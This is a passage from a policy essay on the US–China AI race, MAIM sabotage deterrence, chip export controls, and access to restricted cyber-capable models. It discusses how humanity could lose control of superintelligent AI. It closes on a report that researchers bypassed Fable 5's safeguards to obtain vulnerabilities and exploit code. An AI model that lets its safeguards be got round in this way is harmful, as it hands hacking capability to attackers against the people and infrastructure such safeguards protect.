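He thinks a treaty would fail. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would gain much by secretly building a few more. But a country that secretly restarted its AI programme might gain a decisive advantage. He wants the United States to get clearly ahead first and then offer China a deal, in which China accepts safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

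Amodei proposed something similar in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would use AI to "achieve robust military superiority (the stick)", as quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that gave up competing. In 2017 he had been more worried about the race itself, warning that an American race with China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to the Cairo Review.

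In January 2026 he also called for limits on how democracies use their lead. The Decoder reports that he wanted them to use AI only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic opponents. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he supported new laws to protect civil liberties and urged great caution with autonomous weapons and surveillance. He still opposed helping China's AI industry, which he said was several years behind in producing frontier chips in large numbers.

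### How long a lead would have to be

If a century of technological progress takes ten years, a two-year lead equals 20 years of progress at the normal rate, about the gap between the two sides' technology in the Gulf War. The best Chinese models are only about half a year behind the best American ones, which at that speed equals five years. For a half-year lead to equal 20 years, technology would have to advance 40 times as fast as normal.

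Aschenbrenner writes that in a rapid intelligence explosion, AI could go from human level to far beyond it within a few months, and that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone. So anyone who wants to race on the strength of today's lead has to argue that the explosion will be very fast, as well as that the technology will be powerful.

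A country with a large lead in AI models would still need time to turn it into a lead in weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung) cites sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The country behind can use that time to catch up. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove the delay, but building the first ones would also take time. His example of hacking is stronger because hacking needs no factories.

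A rival could also catch up by stealing the technology. Aschenbrenner thinks a spy could pass on the key methods in a one-hour call, and that a stolen copy of the weights would let China start its own intelligence explosion. If he is right, progress by an American developer with poor security also speeds up China. He therefore wants much stricter security at the laboratories. Katzke and Futerman reply that extreme security might put off talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in a few places would make it easier to attack.

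A decisive advantage is hardest to gain over states with nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of dominance. At the lower level, a state could subdue its rivals in most conflicts, but their nuclear weapons would still work. At the higher level, which the paper calls a strategic monopoly, even nuclear powers would be at that state's mercy.

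Aschenbrenner expects the higher level. He thinks better sensors would find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and missile defences would stop whatever was left. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence.

Simple arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. As Katzke and Futerman observe, the United States would not risk losing one major city even in a war it expected to win. An attacker would therefore need near-perfect results, and good reason to expect them, from an attack it could never have rehearsed in full. A single cyberattack that disabled every weapon at once would avoid this problem, but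 the attacker would have to trust that it worked.

Fearon's doubts apply mainly to strategic monopoly. A state that could cripple a rival's power grid or defeat its conventional army would still be very dangerous. Even a mistaken fear of a first strike can do harm, because it may make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

### Who would control the leader

Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead, which would leave time for safety, with a two-month lead, which would leave none. A half-year American lead is much closer to two months. That lead is also the country's as a whole, so no single company can use the time for safety unless its American rivals slow down too.

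Only the government could make all the leading AI companies slow down for safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it wants to. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended. The administration's voluntary accord with leading companies doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Supporters of racing have mostly shown that the leader could use its lead to work on safety, and they still need to show that it would choose to use it that way.

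A superintelligence that gave a country a decisive advantage over others would also give the people controlling it a decisive advantage at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that those few people, perhaps the heads of one company or part of the security establishment, could overpower the rest of the United States, and that a coup would be much easier for them. A race would make oversight harder because the work would have to be fast and secret. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, objects more bluntly to Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies because of who commands the American armed forces.

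This is a good reply to the claim that an American victory would by itself protect democracy. A Chinese victory could still be worse, since China starts with fewer checks on its leaders. Amodei's limits on surveillance and weapons would help if they were in force before anyone gained the advantage, because afterwards the people they were meant to restrain might be powerful enough to ignore them.

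### The dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI.

The risk of being overtaken is a weak argument against racing by itself, because a country that refuses to race can lose too. The argument is stronger if racing provokes a rival that would otherwise have held back. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national security helps to bring that struggle about. American racing could turn China into a competitor for superintelligence if Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely adopted. But if China's leaders already want superintelligence, American restraint would mostly give them time. The evidence about their aims is too mixed to justify high confidence either way.

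Aschenbrenner accepts that AI could escape control, which is why he wants a long lead. His opponents answer that fear of losing makes people accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues, who cite this case, warn that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk of 10% or more.

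Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that if AI could defeat a superpower's armed forces, as those who favor racing believe, then racing is more dangerous. Such an AI would be the worst kind to lose control of. It would probably also have to improve suddenly, since slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up. Sudden improvement leaves the least time to work out how to control it. They acknowledge that a steady lead could also become decisive, but think this less likely.

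Their own example shows why a government might race anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that cut the Chinese risk to 5% would reverse the decision. A large enough risk of war would too. If building also carried a 15% chance of an equally disastrous attack, the total risk would be 23.5%, higher than the 20% risk of holding back.

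Even without a treaty, a state can reduce the danger of losing control of AI. No country wants its rival's AI to escape, so each has a reason to share methods that keep AI under control. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing would be less useful if the methods also made AI more capable.

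### Would a rival attack first?

If superintelligence really would give its owner dominance over everyone else, its rivals have reason to stop it before it exists. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise what is at stake, but then America would have little reason to race against it.
- America might keep its progress secret, but China could watch its data centres, energy use and researchers.
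- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse whether or not it works, because China keeps pace if it can steal American research and has more reason to attack if it can't.

The argument is flawed because a reason to race is not necessarily a sufficient reason to attack. Racing is fairly cheap for Washington, because private companies pay for most of it, so even a modest chance of a decisive advantage might justify it. Attacking a nuclear power could lead to the destruction of the attacker's own cities, and would make sense only if the attacker were far more certain that superintelligence would be decisive. Two governments could each believe there was a 20% chance of that, and race without considering a strike.

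Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, share some of this doubt. They note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never went ahead, although it had much clearer evidence of the danger than anyone now has about superintelligence.

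But the doubt could disappear quickly. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the trailing countries regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Players in a war game face no real losses, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen. It does suggest that the pressure to attack would grow as the race neared its end, which is when Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be pulling ahead.

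Racing could also cause a war that nobody planned. To save time, governments might hand more military decisions to machines, perhaps even decisions about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capability is much harder to gauge than the number of planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a race for dominance because it invites attack, and a voluntary moratorium because states would break it in secret. They argue that the great powers can already hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Hendrycks's colleagues on the paper include Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI development at Meta.

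In their account, a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it controls the AI or loses control of it, so the rivals would rather disable the project than wait. They would start by spying, then turn to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. A government that expected this would not try for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that this deterrence is the opposite of a race, because it slows both sides down.

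The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is weakest on detection. A nuclear power can wait until somebody attacks it and then retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, on evidence that may be wrong. Waiting for certainty may leave it too late to act, so it may attack a data centre that was only running chatbots.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report whether it was building something dangerous without revealing its secrets, though they call this idea speculative. The scheme would depend heavily on inspections, so it is less of an alternative to an agreement than it first appears.

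Covert sabotage is also an awkward deterrent. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, the developer may fix it and try again without realising the failure was a warning. Or it may blame a foreign government for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make their readiness to act common knowledge and explain in advance how they would escalate. That would reduce misunderstandings, but the victim would still have to work out who was responsible.

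Escalation is the most serious objection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that such protection is impractical. A large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and disloyal staff or hackers might still sabotage it.

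Another proposal is that a state could threaten something other than its rival's AI. That might work, but it would spread the conflict, which is what the critics fear. The other proposed safeguards are more reassuring. States could build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the great powers, but there is little sign of it in how those powers behave. American companies openly pursue superintelligence, and several Chinese ones say they want AGI. Deterrence might begin to work once somebody came close to superintelligence, but each side would then have little time to make its threats believable.

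### Taiwan

Beijing claims Taiwan, the main source of advanced AI chips, as its territory. Aschenbrenner compares this to most of the world's uranium having been in Berlin in 1960. He noted in 2024 that some forecasts for AGI and some for China's readiness to invade Taiwan gave the same year, 2027.

The Cairo Review warns that China could make a sudden move if it believes American companies are close to AGI. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a slower route to the same crisis, in which American technology controls leave China cornered and looking for leverage.

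Attacking Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an American project at the last minute, because it would cut off future chips but leave the millions already in American data centres running. An attack would make more sense years earlier, but Beijing would then have much less evidence that a decisive advantage was coming. AI is therefore more likely to worsen a crisis over Taiwan's status than to start one by itself.

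Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home. That would protect its supply and give China less to gain from blockading Taiwan, but new factories take years to build. Once they were running, the United States might also have less reason to defend Taiwan.

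## What do chip export controls achieve?

American export controls have left Chinese developers short of compute and probably slowed them down, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. The controls have also given Beijing more reason to build its own chip industry. That industry's progress depends more on the bans on chipmaking machines than on the bans on chips.

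### Why governments control chips

Governments can restrict the export of chips more easily than the spread of research ideas or model weights, because chips are physical goods and only a few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI processors, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

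This light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 in the best older machines, so it can print much finer circuits in a single exposure. A factory with older machines can partly make up the difference by exposing each layer several times, but the extra steps take time and ruin more chips. Chinese factories have to do this because ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Reuters reported in 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed one such sale in 2018 but, under American pressure, let the licence expire before ASML shipped the machine.

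The United States claims authority over much of this foreign production through its foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that American export law can cover a product made entirely abroad if its makers used American designs, software or equipment. In December 2024 the United States extended this principle to foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one American chip. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and blacklisted 140 more organisations.

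### From the first ban to the H200

The controls of October 2022 covered chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make certain chips, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022). They restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which was about as powerful as its best chip but slower at exchanging data.

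A year later the government closed this gap. It stopped counting connection speed and began to measure a chip's performance relative to its area, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) reports. It also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company wanted to use the chips.

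Officials rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by how many bits are in each number it works with. An H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | about 15,800 | legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | blocked in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
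| H200 | about 15,800 | possible with a licence since January 2026 |

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the 2023 limits. It is poor at training models, but its fast memory makes it good at running them. The Trump administration blocked sales to China, then allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump announced that China could also buy the much stronger H200 if the US government received a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The default had been to refuse a licence for such a chip, but since January 2026 officials have judged each application on its merits if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit.

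The conditions listed in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of a chip to China to half the number sold for use in the United States and require an independent laboratory to check every shipment. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a heated debate over whether these safeguards were too weak or so strict that they made sales effectively impossible. It is hard to tell because Beijing also limits H200 imports, so low sales could result from either government's rules.

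### The worldwide rule that never took effect

Biden's last big chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from January 2025, would have extended licensing to chip sales worldwide and added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. Eighteen allies could still have imported chips freely, and other countries not under arms embargoes could have imported limited amounts without a licence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

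The American chip industry's association objected to the country quotas, arguing that they would restrict a vast range of mainstream products, including consumer ones, even for buyers who wanted only a few chips (SIA, 2025). In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The announcement left companies unsure whether the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned firms outside China still applied. The government confirmed a year later that it did, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). During that year, some sellers may have broken the rule by shipping chips they believed they were allowed to ship.

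### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also get compute without buying chips, by renting it from data centres in other countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that data centres in Southeast Asia were among those they used. The Commerce Department's own text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts this with two separate licences:

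- Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of compute to a company from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Anyone who sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence whatever the chips are for. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.

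An American company can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it still needs one to rent a lot of that compute to a Chinese customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the limit on renting has no exemption for American operators. The limit also covers chips already in place. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

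The limit on renting is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, these chips would need about seven months to repeat the final training of Kimi K2.5 and nearly seven years to repeat GPT-5's, based on Epoch AI's compute estimates. Within the limit, a Chinese company can run experiments or serve customers, but it could not train a competitive frontier model quickly. Spreading a training run over several data centres would not help, because the rule adds up the computing power of data centres that share work.

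The government may not have the legal power to do all this. According to WilmerHale, the bureau used to tell companies that its rules did not cover providing compute as a service. The bureau also backed a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. If a court struck down the limit on renting, the licences for the five countries would probably survive, because they cover ordinary shipments of goods.

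### How much gets around the controls

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes an alleged case in which intermediaries moved Nvidia-powered servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $30,000 to $50,000, that would be about 50,000 to 80,000 chips. If the allegation is true, the low end of the 2024 range is a poor guide to smuggling since then.

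The median of 140,000 chips is less than 1% of the world's compute in May 2026. But it is a large number for China. An American official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

Renting may have supplied even more. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to spend about $6.8 billion that year on computing abroad, though ByteDance said the report was wrong. At the same prices, that would buy roughly 140,000 to 230,000 chips, or fewer after paying for buildings and electricity. One company's reported plan is a poor basis for estimating how much China rents in total.

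### How much have the controls slowed China?

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said OpenAI could devote enormous compute to research on the next generation of models, while his team needed most of its compute to serve customers. DeepSeek was already doing well when Liang spoke, so he had less reason to exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak model.

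Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. Huawei's and Cambricon's targets for 2026 add up to 1.25 million chips. Even if they met those targets and every chip were as good as an H100, which is generous, the total would equal only about 6% of the world's compute in May 2026.

The controls explain only part of China's small share of the world's compute, since its companies are also short of capital.

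Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, but the controls were in force throughout that time, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. The early controls also let Chinese companies buy capable chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. R1 is therefore better evidence that the first version of the controls was weak than that controls can't work.

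The controls may also limit how widely China uses AI more than they limit the quality of its best model. A company can concentrate its scarce chips on one training run and still lack enough to serve millions of users. That would be a problem for a government whose main aim is adoption.

### Have they made China more self-reliant?

The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls, and set up a national investment fund for it in 2014. But Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy slower Chinese chips while they could freely buy Nvidia's. The controls gave them a reason, and their orders help pay for the next generation of Chinese chips.

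Huawei's target of 750,000 chips for 2026 is almost four times what the American official thought it could make in 2025, though it may miss that target. The Chinese state has also committed more firmly to buying Chinese chips. Reuters reported that in 2025 it told new state-funded data centres to use nothing else.

Bans on Nvidia's chips create demand for Chinese ones, but controls on chipmaking machines limit supply, because Chinese factories are short of good lithography machines and fast memory. Relaxing the bans on chips would give China more compute at once, while relaxing the controls on machines would give it the means to make its own chips for years. The case for keeping the controls on machines is therefore stronger than the case for keeping the bans on chips, and it holds even if the bans have helped Huawei.

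The chip shortage has probably also made Chinese developers more efficient. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with perhaps an eleventh of the compute. But Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and American companies can use them with many more chips. Efficiency therefore does more to keep China close than to put it ahead.

### To sell or to withhold

Nvidia and David Sacks argue for selling American chips to China. They say that if Chinese developers can't buy them, they will write their software for Huawei's chips, and Huawei will then have a better product to sell to the rest of the world. Anthropic and other supporters of tighter controls answer that Chinese developers lack compute more than anything else, so each shipment helps them catch up.

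What export controls achieve depends largely on whether Huawei can make enough chips for China. As long as it can't, it will sell every chip it makes, so an H200 from Nvidia adds to China's compute without taking a sale from Huawei. Sacks's argument for selling to China gets stronger as Huawei's output grows and the two companies compete for the same orders. But Beijing's limits on H200 imports make it doubtful that selling would keep China dependent on American chips for long.

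The argument in Washington became more heated in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of the controls, resigned after revelations about his private life. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, one of these involved a former executive of a Singapore-based company under scrutiny over suspected chip smuggling. The new rule came out days later.

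Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several agencies had wanted to blacklist that company, Megaspeed. *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May. Unusually, the Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its new rule.

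Huang got his job back on 23 November with Trump's help. But an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* expects Democrats to push for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January.

American policy is now hard to defend, whether one supports or opposes export controls. A Chinese company may apply to buy thousands of H200s and install them in China, where American officials can barely monitor their use. A data centre in Singapore needs a licence to rent the same company more than about 750 H200s, although inspectors could visit Singapore much more easily. Officials could remove the inconsistency through case-by-case review by refusing most of the applications to buy H200s or approving most of the rentals.

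### China's answer in minerals

China can also restrict materials that American industry needs. It produces 99% of the world's raw gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use gallium, germanium and antimony in products such as chips, satellites and weapons.

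In December 2024, a day after the American controls on memory, Beijing banned exports of these three metals to the United States. In April 2025, China put controls on seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and it widened the controls that October, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The October rules also copied the American method by covering some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

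The threat worked. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, China paused its newest controls and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for one year. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) explains that the rule had extended export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Years of diplomatic protest had rarely got Washington to give up an export control.

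China's Commerce Ministry again threatened countermeasures when the November 2026 rule came out, but a week later it extended the pause on its metals ban until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to American military users is still in force despite the pause. Exporters still need ordinary Chinese licences, so Beijing could slow deliveries without formally ending the truce.

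The two-month extension is probably meant to leave room for bargaining, since the wider trade truce runs out on 10 January and the data centres' deadline comes in February. Beijing also has reason to limit its use of mineral embargoes. Producers elsewhere can recover gallium as a by-product of aluminium refining if the price is high enough, and a long embargo would encourage them to invest, just as the chip controls have encouraged Huawei.

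### What other countries lose

The November rule is narrower than Biden's worldwide rule, but it gives the countries on its list less certainty. Biden's rule set quotas that governments could plan around, while under the new rule officials decide each case, considering how well a country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the bureau threatens import restrictions and other penalties against any that tolerate evasion.

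The exemption for American companies also affects who owns the data centres. A Brazilian company that wants its own advanced chips has to wait for a licence. Amazon and Microsoft can install the same chips in Brazil without one, so renting from them may be easier. The compute would still be in Brazil, but an American company would own it and could cut off its customers.

How much this will hurt is still unclear. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) points out that nobody has said how many shipments to Brazil need a licence, and officials might approve most of them quickly. Malaysia is already adapting. Its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

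Close relations with Washington do not guarantee unrestricted access either. Washington eased controls for the United Arab Emirates in July, but the country still needs licences except for deals that involve only approved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Israeli companies that design advanced chips now need individual US approval before a foreign factory can freely ship the chips it makes for them, even if no Chinese customer is involved.

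## Who owns the most capable AI today, and who can use it?

A few American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and the most capable models. In much of the world, anyone with an account can use the public versions. The versions with the fewest limits on hacking and biology go only to organisations that the developers, and sometimes the American government, have approved.

### Chips, data centres, models and applications

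Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, but a few large companies own most of the computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to around 5 million H100 chips. Most of that comes from chips it designs itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than the other four do.

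Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad. Everyone else owns about a quarter, including smaller American cloud companies such as CoreWeave and all owners in Europe, India and the Gulf.

The companies that own the most compute are not always the ones that build the best models. Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five leading developers were using in December 2025:

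| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents (90% range) | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2 million) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5 million) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7 million) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6 million) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million (0.55–0.7 million) | its own data centres |

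OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, but they own their models. The strongest models now come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* has a table of test results in which Fable 5.2, the company's newest public model, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on every test that lists both, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest on a test of business tasks. Anthropic chose the tests, so the table is better evidence of who the main competitors are than of how they rank.

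Nobody has a sound estimate of market shares in AI applications. OpenAI has around a billion users, but Google and Meta also run AI inside search engines and advertising systems that people use without choosing an AI product. Revenue is a poor guide too, because developers have counted sales through cloud companies differently. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic books all the revenue from such sales, while OpenAI booked only 20% before 2026.

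### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. It also rents data centres to Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, and trains competing models. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic and Google, rents data-centre capacity to both.

A cloud company with such ties can profit from AI even if its own models fail. The developer gets compute without building data centres, but it needs a rival's help to grow. A sudden cut-off is unlikely, because the cloud company would lose a lot of revenue and because OpenAI and Anthropic both buy from several suppliers. A shortage of compute is a more realistic danger, because Google would have to choose between supplying its paying customers and supplying its own laboratory.

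According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, both developers are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's chips in 2026. Anthropic would not have to rent the chips it owned, but it would still depend on Google for new ones.

### Where the data centres are

Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford mapped the hubs where large cloud companies rent out AI chips. They found 132, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. The hubs were in only 33 countries, or 32 in some reports of the study. Nine of the 33 had only chips suited to running finished models, not training new ones. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

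A country can host data centres that foreign companies own. American companies run 87 of the hubs, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, so at least 61 of those are outside the United States. South Africa has four AI data centres, and iAfrica reports that foreign companies own them all. A host government can apply its laws to the building, but the foreign owner decides which chips to install and may also have to obey its own government.

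The Oxford study counts hubs rather than chips, so it counts a small hub the same as a very large one. The United States has only a fifth of the hubs but hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' survey of AI supercomputers. The Oxford study also leaves out data centres that companies built only for themselves.

### Use in rich and poor countries

The World Bank found that in 2024 the United States hosted 50% of the world's secure internet servers, other high-income countries 41%, and all other countries 9%. Per person, the United States had about 200 times as many servers as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. Most of these servers don't run AI. The World Bank also found that high-income countries had 97% of the capacity on a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers. That list relies on owners to submit their machines,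 so it misses many private and Chinese ones.

The gap in use is much smaller, because a person in Ghana can use a chatbot that runs in Ireland. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the share of people who use AI ranges from over half the population in some countries to probably under 10% in others. But these estimates include a student who asks a free chatbot one question a month and a programmer who runs several AI agents all day as one user each. If heavy users are mostly in rich countries, which seems likely given the cost, the gap in how much AI people use is wider than the gap in the number of users.

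### Who gets the restricted models

Until 2026, the main barriers to using the best models were price, language, internet access and living in a country that developers did not serve. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Other developers soon began restricting releases too.

| Model or function | Who received it | Who decided |
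|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, June 2026 | about 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with the US government and others |
| Mythos 5, after 26 June 2026 | a set of American organisations | the US government approved their access |
| Full hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | the US government and unnamed companies | OpenAI |
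| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | selected security customers | OpenAI |

Anthropic manages early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and gave the early users up to $100 million in credits to search important software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first group found more than 10,000 serious flaws. For the second group, Anthropic looked for organisations whose failure would do the most damage, including power, water and healthcare companies. It estimated that an attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

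OpenAI chose its testers in a similar way but less openly. They were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, and OpenAI would not name the companies (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the White House had reviewed Astra under a voluntary scheme and asked for no changes to its safeguards (Cumhuriyet, *OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra modelini duyurdu! Üst düzey güvenlik açıklarını buluyor*).

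Companies have since begun taking applications for access as well as choosing users themselves. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes an application process for that model, which OpenAI trained to attack only the targets a researcher has permission to test. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic now has three levels of access for security teams.

The restricted model can be the same underlying model that other customers use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. How much of the model customers can use therefore depends on who they are.

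### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5 for selected partners. Two days later, Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). They had got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. At least five other companies contacted the administration.

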